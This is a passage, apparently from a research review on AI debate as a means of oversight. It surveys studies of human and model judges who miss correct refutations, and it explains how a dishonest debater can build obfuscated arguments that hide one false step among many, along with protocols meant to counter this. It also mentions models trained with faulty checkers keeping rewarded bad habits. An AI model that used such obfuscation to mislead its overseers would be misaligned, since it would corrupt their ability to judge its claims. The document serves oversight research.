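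Alice is trained by the same update rule, so her behaviour depends on whether false claims win less often than true ones. Suppose the false factorisation works equally well against true and false claims. When the judge knows number theory, Bob learns to use the theorem against false claims and wins 65% of the time. Against true claims he has only the factorisation, which wins 45% of the time. Alice therefore wins 55% of her debates with the true claim and 35% with the false one, so training moves her towards the truth.

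Before the lay judge, Bob ends up using the factorisation whatever Alice claims, and she wins 45% of the time whether her claim is true or false. Because the false claim wins as often as the true one, any small advantage can make it spread. If it sounds a little more natural and wins 50% of the time, and she starts by making it in one debate out of ten, she will be making it in about 69% of debates after 60 steps.

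### Bringing a lost refutation back

Replacing the lay judge with a better one may not undo this. In the idealised rule, no reply ever disappears completely, which *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes is true of the method in general. If Bob trained for 50 steps with the lay judge and then switched to the judge who knows number theory, the theorem would become as likely as the factorisation after another 47 steps.

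Real training can only reward arguments that Bob writes. After 50 steps with the lay judge, he would cite the theorem about once in 11,000 attempts. If training sampled eight critiques at a time, only about one group in 1,400 would contain the theorem, and the better judge could not reward it in the others. Rad and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model never produces a correct solution, so this kind of training can't teach it one.

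Egashira and colleagues mixed a perfect checker into training from the start. Using it once every ten steps mostly fixed the runs that would otherwise have stopped improving too early. For runs that would have collapsed, they needed it every other step. Even then, the model usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. By analogy, Bob might learn to give the theorem and the false factorisation together.

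Developers can also keep a refutation from becoming too rare by penalising a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a weight β. In the simple model, each reply's probability then settles at a value proportional to its starting probability times exp(w_i / β). With β = 0.05, the probabilities are the same as after 20 steps of training without the penalty, so the theorem would stay at 3.5% with the lay judge. A stronger penalty would keep the theorem more common, but would also hold back improvements that Bob should make.

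### Where real training differs

The worked example keeps Alice's behaviour fixed while Bob learns. In self-play both change together, so each reply's win rate depends on the opponent's current behaviour. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) uses the same update for several learners and averages each action's value over the other players' current behaviour. Its convergence guarantee covers games in which one function tracks every player's gains. Debaters have opposed interests, so the guarantee doesn't generally apply to them. Bob might use the theorem to refute certain claims until Alice stops making them, lose the habit for lack of practice, and then face those claims again.

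The example also treats Bob's arguments as separate options, but a language model produces all of them with the same weights, so rewarding one can make similar ones more likely. This could help Bob if winning with one counterexample leads him to look for others, but it could hurt him if the false critiques that win when Alice is right carry over to debates in which she is wrong. The model that learned to write "python" generalized in this way, picking up a style of answering along with the word.

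Finally, real algorithms estimate win rates from small samples, so a rare argument can disappear by chance. Rad and colleagues found a second cause in their analysis of GRPO. When several correct solutions earn the same reward, the idealised rule keeps their proportions constant, but GRPO increases the share of whichever was most common at the start until it replaces the others. An uncommon correct refutation could therefore disappear even if the judge never made a mistake.

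## Which correct refutations human and model judges miss

Few studies of debate count missed refutations. Most compare judges' verdicts with the right answers, which shows how often judges err but not which arguments they missed.

The closest thing to a count of missed refutations comes from debates between people, in which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of every wrong verdict (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). Liu and colleagues measured how far rhetoric moves people's verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, compares the accuracy of people and models before and after they read a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested model judges on programs and puzzles, and had another model label how those judges reasoned.

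| Study | Judges | What it measured | Does it count missed refutations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Accuracy, and the causes of each wrong verdict | Nearly: it counts clear arguments that the judge overlooked |
| Liu and colleagues | People | Change in verdicts when one side uses rhetoric | No |
| Carro and colleagues | People and models | Accuracy before and after a debate | No |
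| Elasky and colleagues | Models | How well verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, and whether judges checked claims | Only in single printed cases |

### Overlooking the argument

Most of the debaters in the 2023 study belonged to New York University's debate team. In each debate, two debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge hadn't, and they could quote short passages from it. One defended the right answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time across 154 debates. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. Judges were right 74% of the time in that setup.

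Michael and colleagues then tagged each wrong verdict with its causes, often more than one. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. The percentages are consistent with a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so this happened in about nine debates. That is a very small sample, and some of the nine arguments may have been direct evidence for the right answer rather than refutations of the wrong one. The researchers also already knew the right answer when they judged these arguments clear.

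Wrong verdicts with other tags may also involve missed refutations. In 29% of wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to the judge's false intuition, and some of those judges may have read a good refutation and not believed it. In 17%, the judge had misread the question.

The honest debater was the most common cause of wrong verdicts, failing to present important evidence when it was needed in 46% of them and failing to respond to the other debater in 21%. More skill would help in those debates, but it wouldn't obviously help when the argument was already clear.

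Judges also miss refutations by ending debates too early. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after a single round, in which both sides had written their opening statements without seeing the other's. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before the debaters could answer the new reasoning. The scoring encouraged this a little because it deducted 0.05 points from the judge for each extra round, which gave a judge who felt almost certain a reason to stop. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. Judges can't stop early under a protocol with a fixed number of turns, like DeepMind's.

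Some judges were wrong much less often than others. The two best judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them. But a judge's confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When judges in these debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. In the other 12%, the debater with the false answer would have received a reward of at least 0.95 if the judge's probability were the training reward.

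### Giving it too little weight

A judge can understand a correct refutation and still side with the opponent because the opponent writes more impressively. Liu and colleagues ran a relevant experiment using four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent person whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side spoke three times, first to set out facts, then to argue, then to rebut.

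The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four ways. The anchoring version was meant to fix the judge on a framing given early. The verbose version was longer and added a supporting reason. The fallacious version used faulty reasoning such as straw men and false dilemmas, and the jargon version used technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing. Each of the four original debates was rewritten twice in each way for each side, which made 68 debates including the originals. Each participant read one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

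Each rewrite changed only one side's speeches. When the rewriting favoured the case against the innocent person, the case against the real culprit lost votes even though its speeches, including the rebuttals, stayed the same word for word. The 8.6-point shift towards the rewritten side, mentioned earlier, pools all four kinds of rewriting and has a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. This shift is half the full effect of switching the rhetoric from one side to the other, as participants were about 17 points more likely to choose a side when the rhetoric was on that side than when it was on the other.

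The experiment can't show which kind of rhetoric caused the effect. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, but none was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that they differed from each other.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be for ordinary rhetoric. Before any person saw a rewritten debate, six language models judged it, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. Participants therefore saw rhetoric that had already worked on at least one judge. The other side's text was also fixed, so the opponent never answered the rewritten speeches. A real debater could have pointed out the false dilemma. On the other hand, nobody had trained the writer against human verdicts,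 and such training would select for persuasive rhetoric much more strongly than one round of screening does.

The rewriting favoured the culprit's accuser as often as the opponent, so some of these shifts were towards the right verdict. The result shows that participants' votes depended partly on something other than the evidence. We can't tell how many correct refutations participants failed to credit, because nobody recorded which rebuttals were sound or whether participants had understood them.

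When asked after giving their verdict, only 30% of participants could identify the side that had used the rhetoric, and 11% could name the kind. Those who identified the side correctly had voted for it less often than the rest (48% against 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them from it, but people who had already rejected a side may instead have been more willing to call it biased.

The kind of evidence people focused on also seems to matter. Among the 242 who explained their verdicts, those who wrote about physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the others, who wrote about things like motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This is only a correlation, but it may be that a refutation based on a footprint or a locked door is easier to weigh than one about motive.

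Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. If order caused this gap, it would matter more than all the rhetoric. But each story kept the same order throughout, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could come from the latter two being harder.

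### Believing it against a prior view

The judges in the New York debates started with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. This is a good way to test whether debate conveys information, but it doesn't test how judges respond to refutations that contradict what they already think.

Carro and colleagues built their experiment around such refutations. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, with one true claim and one false claim in every pair. Each false claim fitted a wider false belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will readily believe that American policy in the 1970s was only about exploratory research. The policy actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three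 rounds, each defending one claim in at most 100 words a turn. The judge chose a claim before and after the debate.

In the debate group, the share of people who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which fits 38 and then 53 people in a group of 92. In the consultancy group, where people heard only one adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start ten points lower than the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a drift back towards 50%, but it also finished about nine points higher.

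More than 40% of people still chose the false claim after reading three rounds in which a strong model argued against it. Nobody checked whether the model's arguments were correct refutations, so these can't all be counted as missed refutations, but many of the debates probably contained one. More confident people were again only somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger group that included people who went on to discuss the debate with others, 61.3% were right after reading it, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

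Models have no comparable beliefs on these topics, since they mostly know the facts already. Carro and colleagues therefore assigned the judge a belief in its prompt, using the true general belief in one set of runs and the false one in another. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it started with. With the false belief, it chose the true claim 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With the true belief, the rate rose from 91.4% to 93.4%.

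The fall from 13.1% to 8.1% is about ten verdicts in 200, and the main text gives no significance test for it. Copies of the same model that later conferred in panels of three had also moved that way after the debate, from 10.9% to 3.9%, so it may well be real. Other models behaved differently:

| Judge | No assigned belief | True and false beliefs combined | False belief only |
|---|---|---|---|
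| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% | rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% | rose |

The figures are accuracy before and after the debate. Only GPT-5.2's change was significant with no assigned belief, while the gains of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were significant in the combined column. Three small open models got worse with no assigned belief, including Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

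GPT-5.2's results are a reason not to read the false-belief column as a measure of how strongly models resist correct refutations. Without an assigned belief, it gained more from the debates than any other judge in the table, but when told to hold a false belief, it lost more than any other. It seems unlikely that the same model could follow a refutation in one case and miss it in the other. The prompt asked the judge to respond authentically from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict for a model. A judge that keeps the false belief may just be playing its assigned role.

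Claude Sonnet 4 changed its mind more in both directions after hearing a single adviser than after a debate. With an adviser, it improved from 11% to 21% when it started with the false belief and dropped from 92% to 75% when it started with the true one. A further possible reason is that a debate always includes some arguments for the judge's starting view, which a judge inclined to keep that view may rely on, while an adviser sometimes gives only arguments against it.

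These results don't show how a model judge would treat a refutation of a falsehood it had learned in training, which is the case that matters for debate. The claims were also simple facts that the researchers wrote themselves, without having experts in each field verify them. Judges could be less likely to reward a refutation that needs several steps of reasoning.

### Checking it

A judge with no stake in either answer can still fail to test what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues looked for this failure on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle asks the solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the problem and the whole answer, so the debaters had no hidden information to reveal.

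A strong model wrote an answer, and a second copy of the model acted as critic and decided whether to agree with it. Both copies argued their positions, and a weaker model judged the answer. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers in a form of consultancy where the first copy defended its own answer without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that never rejects anything. Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 75% accurate and has missed every correct refutation. The F1 score for a class of answers is

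F1 = 2 × (answers the judge correctly put in the class) / (answers the judge put in the class + answers that belong in it)

This judge scores 2 × 75 / (100 + 75), or 0.86, for right answers and 0 for wrong answers, because the judge found none of the wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.43. If another judge catches 15 of the 25 wrong answers but also rejects 5 right ones, accuracy rises only to 85%, while the two F1 scores become 0.90 and 0.67 and macro-F1 rises to 0.78. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to finding wrong answers and recognising right ones, however rare the wrong ones are.

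Debate produced a higher macro-F1 than consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checks, such as tracing the code or testing an example.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
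| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points, so the gains across the three pairings range from roughly 7 to 16 points.

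Where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to test. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique without checking whether it was true. The drop in checking is striking for gpt-oss-20B, which usually did its own checking when it had no critique to read.

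With only five pairings, this is just a promising hypothesis. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the data can't show whether a judge that checks would benefit from a mediocre critic, or whether one that rarely checks would benefit from an excellent critic. Claude Opus supplied all the labels for checking, and no person verified them. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how many correct refutations a judge failed to check when its verdict was wrong.

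In one case, the judge caught a wrong answer by checking the critic's refutation itself. The task was to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. (A subtree is a node together with everything below it.) The generator's program reported failure only if s was less than n. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the answer without a debate, it traced the sample inputs and one easy case, checked off each feature of the code, and accepted the answer. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the sum can never be less than 2n − 1, which is the sum for a star: n for the root's subtree, plus 1 for each of the n − 1 single nodes attached to the root. The judge worked this out again for three nodes, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and made up a test case that neither debater had mentioned. It rejected the answer because the program accepted a sum that no tree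 could have.

Another printed case shows the opposite. The generator's program would print 4 for the input 0, but the correct output is 1. In its last speech, the critic named this input and its correct output but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. gpt-oss-20B replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for the input 0 and correctly printed 1, but the code contained no such rule. The judge accepted the answer with a stated confidence of 0.99.

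Elasky and colleagues present this as a correct counterexample that the judge ignored. By the stricter definition used so far, it is a near miss, since one of the critic's premises was false. That error shouldn't have mattered, because the judge could have found both the critic's mistake and the generator's by tracing three short lines of code for the input 0.

Telling a judge to check an answer doesn't guarantee that it really will, either. The main prompt for the code tasks told the judge to work through an example, to distrust the generator's defence of itself, and to require a concrete failing input before ruling an answer wrong. In one debate, the program was correct and both debaters had correctly described how it worked, but Qwen3.5-35B invented a bug and overruled them. The line of code directly above the supposed bug prevented it. Removing these instructions helped Qwen3.5-35B when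 it had no critic, but made gpt-oss-20B worse, partly because more of its verdicts were in a format the software couldn't read.

A critic helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 without a critic but stayed at about 0.84 with one. The larger judge could find many of the flaws without a critic.

When a judge passed over an objection at first, further argument rarely changed the verdict. In the three pairings where debate helped, verdicts after only the critic's opening matched those after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Judges that checked objections themselves also didn't always need the critic to press them. On one puzzle, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, returned to an objection the critic had raised and then dropped, tested it against all five worked examples in the puzzle, and rejected the wrong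 answer on that basis.

### Ruling against the answer

A judge inclined to accept answers is harder to convince with a refutation than with a defence. This bias can lead it to accept wrong answers, which the programming experiments with faulty checkers suggested harms training more than rejecting correct ones.

People tend to accept a system's answers when they know it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers and explanations. The participants could check the model's claims online. Half of them also received a list of points worth looking up, written by GPT-4, but the list gave no overall advantage. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

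In an earlier experiment by the same team, people who chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who also saw a short argument for each option reached 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. The team suspects that success in some older studies came from people answering from their own knowledge when they could and deferring to the model when they couldn't. A judge who does this will look accurate as long as the model is mostly right, but will ignore correct refutations on the questions the judge knows least about. The two experiments show how strongly people tend to accept a model's answers, but neither used a full debate, so they don't show how much a persistent critic would weaken that tendency.

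For model judges, the error rates in Elasky and colleagues make it possible to work out how often each judge accepted a wrong answer, and how often its critic did:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no critic | Wrong answers accepted, with critic | Wrong answers the critic endorsed | Right answers rejected, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61% | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49% | 22% | 22% | 0% |
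| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 47% | 51% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 42% | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | about 38% | 43% | 37% | 12% |

All five judges were much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, even with a critic arguing. The critic made a large difference in the first three rows, but no difference, or perhaps a slightly harmful one, in the last two.

This leaning depends on what the judge sees and how it is instructed. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected about a third of the right answers on the puzzles, and it made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. Once the generator added a defence, wrong rejections nearly disappeared and wrong acceptances jumped. An explanation of how the answer works seems to make a judge accept it whether or not it is right. On the code tasks, the judge was also instructed to favour "correct" when in doubt, which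 added to the leaning.

The critic column changes how to interpret the rest of the table. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 47% of wrong answers with a critic present, but its critic had endorsed 51% of them. In many of those debates, the judge was probably not ignoring a refutation, because the critic had raised none.

The same rates also put rough limits on how often judges overruled a critic who had rightly objected. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 8.7% of all debates and the critic endorsed one in 7.2%, so the critic opposed a wrong answer and lost in at least 1.5% of debates and at most 8.7%. For Qwen3-4B the limits are 1.9% and 14.9%. For the other three judges the lower limit is zero, and the upper limits run from 8.3% to 18.5%. Comparing each verdict with the critic's position on the same question would give exact figures, though some of the objections counted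 might be partly false, like the one that misstated the program's output.

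## Refutations that are correct but too hard to check

The judge that accepted the program with the wrong output for input 0 could have caught the error by tracing three lines of code. But judges have no way to test some correct refutations, so even an unbiased judge can't give them credit.

Suppose an unbiased judge thinks that Alice's answer is 75% likely to be right. Bob raises an objection that the judge can't check, and the judge knows that a critic would raise one like it whether or not the answer was right. The objection is therefore not evidence either way, so the judge should stay at 75%. Bob then gets a reward of 0.25, the same as for an objection he had made up. The judge has no bias to correct, so it needs more time, better tools or a different kind of argument.

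### What puts a flaw out of reach

An honest debater may know exactly what is wrong with an argument and still be unable to show it in the space allowed. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a physics debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over. The argument used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one step and only the ice in another. An honest debater could see the switch but had only 250 characters for an argument, and attempts to explain it to a lay judge didn't work reliably.

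Sometimes Bob can tell that an answer is wrong but can't say why. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) suggest how this could happen when a model looks for flawed summaries. The model might recognise the writer's style and guess that this writer often makes mistakes. The guess may be good, but it gives the judge nothing to look for in the summary. Strictly speaking, the judge hasn't missed a refutation here, because Bob has none to state.

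Sometimes neither debater can find the flaw, although both know there is one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, an enormous number that a quick test shows is not prime, without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob can prove that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably say which without factoring the number, which neither debater can do. His refutation is correct, but it doesn't point to a step that the judge could examine.

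### OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried out debate with people in every role. One expert honestly defended the right answer to a question, another defended a wrong answer, and a judge without their expertise had to choose. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate, because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, not just a small average one.

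The early debates were free exchanges of statements of up to 350 characters. They didn't work reliably even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to steer the debate away from their weak points. The team kept adding rules to stop such tactics, and over the next year the list grew:

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule that the researchers added |
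|---|---|
| Dodge questions and change the subject | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides it |
| Shift between two meanings of a term | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Make true claims that mislead when taken together | The opponent can dispute which answer the claims support |
| Return to the same question for ever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
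| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is right | Scores depend on the accuracy of the probabilities, not on who wins |

Cross-examination deals with the iceberg. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment of the original statement, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which step will come under attack, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning. If it says that the term covers only the ice, the honest debater can reply that more displacement by the ice doesn't mean more displacement in total. If it says that the term includes the air, the honest debater can reply that the air escapes and doesn't sink. If different copies disagree, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. A flaw that took too long to explain becomes one that the judge can see in two quotations. (People can't be copied, so the team designed substitutes, such as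 letting a debater go back and replay the debate after a surprising answer.)

Workers from an online platform judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the researchers accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

All these rules still left a problem, because an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes had argued both sides of a question about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. She was fairly sure this argument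 was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose by making what they call an obfuscated argument. Such an argument has many steps, only a few of which are false, and neither debater knows which ones.

The recipe is easiest to follow in logic. Alice wants to defend F, which is false. She picks a statement P that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false, then claims both "P" and "if P, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If P is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise it is the first. Bob knows that one claim is false but can't tell which.

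Alice can then split each claim again. To defend P, she picks another even-odds statement, Q, and claims "if Q, then P" and "if that conditional holds, then P". When P is true, both of these hold. When P is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on Q. She does the same with her other claim, and now one claim in four is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. If Bob guesses at each split, he has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

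In the debate about primes below 16, Bob could trace the false count to one number because he could count the primes in every range. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate for longer ones. Suppose Alice's total is too high by eight, and 20 rounds of halving would divide the range into about a million short ones. She can spread the excess so that perhaps only eight of these have a wrong count. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half contains more of the excess. If he chooses at random, he reaches a wrong count about once in 131,000 debates, and in the rest Alice's last claim is true.

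### Why "there is a mistake somewhere" earns nothing

Bob can still say truthfully that one of Alice's steps must be false, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is entirely sound. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is safe to trust and the other says probably contains a hidden flaw. If the judge picks a step and checks it, the step will always be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the flawed one.

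Suppose sound and flawed arguments are equally common, each has 1,000 steps, and a flawed one has a single false step. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the flaw 98% of the time, so finding no error should lower the judge's probability that the argument is flawed only from 50% to 49.5%. Ruling for the critic at that point would reward doubting every long argument, including correct ones, while ruling against the critic would let the other debater win with any falsehood hidden among enough steps.

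Honest arguments in the physics debates could be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two of them as trees of claims, and each tree had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was over whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. Even a gap this small matters, because if 30 independent claims are each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 29%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

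A judge might still learn to recognise obfuscation by its style. In the RSA example, the honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor proves little because factoring is very hard, whereas a mistake in the proof of a simple test would be much easier to find. Barnes and Christiano accept this for RSA but say that the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A reader of their post suggested debating whether the opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion might rest on having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy, which a layperson can't check either.

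Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Their evidence comes from a small group working closely together, and according to replies under the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater had easier ways to cause confusion.

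### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

Bob can fail to explain a flaw even when Alice has not tried to obfuscate her answer. Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tried to measure how often a model detects flaws that it can't explain. They trained language models of five sizes to summarise some aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques. Each model learned all three tasks, so in principle it could use any mistake it recognised in one task when doing the others.

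One method compares two ways of choosing between a pair of answers. In the first, the model picks the answer it rates as less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins. If the model's ratings lead to better choices than its critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that it doesn't explain.

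For summaries, the ratings led to better choices than the critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. The ratings also did better on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a formula. The critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task. The ratings' lead on summaries is more telling because the comparison slightly favours critiques. The person discards invalid critiques, so the model can try objections that are less likely to be valid.

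However, a weakness of the summary results is that people decided which summaries were good. The same study found that people overlook flaws, since they found about 50% more when they had a model's critiques.

These 2022 models had learned from human examples, without reinforcement learning. Bob's slow progress with the judge in the DeepMind experiment may reflect a similar gap in newer models, but that result doesn't separate his difficulties from the judge's. Saunders and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having people rate each critique directly.

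### Splitting the dispute

If Bob does know where the flaw is, he may still be able to show it to the judge, even in a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large change to a program in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob, acting as code reviewer, says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes one step, where the function calls a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

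How little a judge can get away with reading is the subject of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They treat a computation as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits (zeros or ones) into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her computation or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, looks up the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks that one gate. For a circuit with m gates, the judge reads at most

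log₂(m) + 3 bits

With a million gates, this is about 23 bits, and with a trillion it is about 43. The judge reads almost none of Alice's transcript, even if it is immense. The method also works if the computation is the checking of an earlier debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

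They put the number of queries the judge needs at around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but this is better read as a minimum. Their proof shows that the judge needs at least about 20 queries if the answer depends on every bit of the input. The number that is sure to be enough rises slowly with the size of the computation that Alice writes out.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list two open problems: debaters with limited power, and whether real language models can debate this efficiently at all. If Bob can't locate the flaw, he has to guess again at each split. Developers could require Alice to write out a complete argument in steps that a person can check, as earlier work on debate did. But in the software example, she would then have to document every piece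 of the code so fully that no plausible objection remained, and debate was meant to avoid that work.

### Scoring doubts as probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the main proposal in the 2025 paper, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely it is to be in each place. Alice is the prover, who builds the argument, and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger if Bob thinks her answer likely.
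2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The scoring rule works out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice named, she gains the difference, scaled for the round. If they differ in the other direction, she loses it.
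5. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and the scoring rule compares the verdict with Bob's probability in the same way.

The game is still zero-sum, but the stakes rise each round, so Alice makes up for her earlier losses if she catches Bob in a late inconsistency.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten necessary steps. Bob says that one is false and is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each step a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a step, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks that step. If one step is false and she doesn't know which, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. If all ten steps are true, she gains 0.1 every time. Bob makes the same claim in both cases and the judge checks only one step, but over many debates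 Bob loses points if his claims are false and breaks even if they are true.

In code review, this means Bob can doubt a program without finding the bug. Alice then has to provide enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doesn't fully trust any single test.

### Arguments that depend on every step

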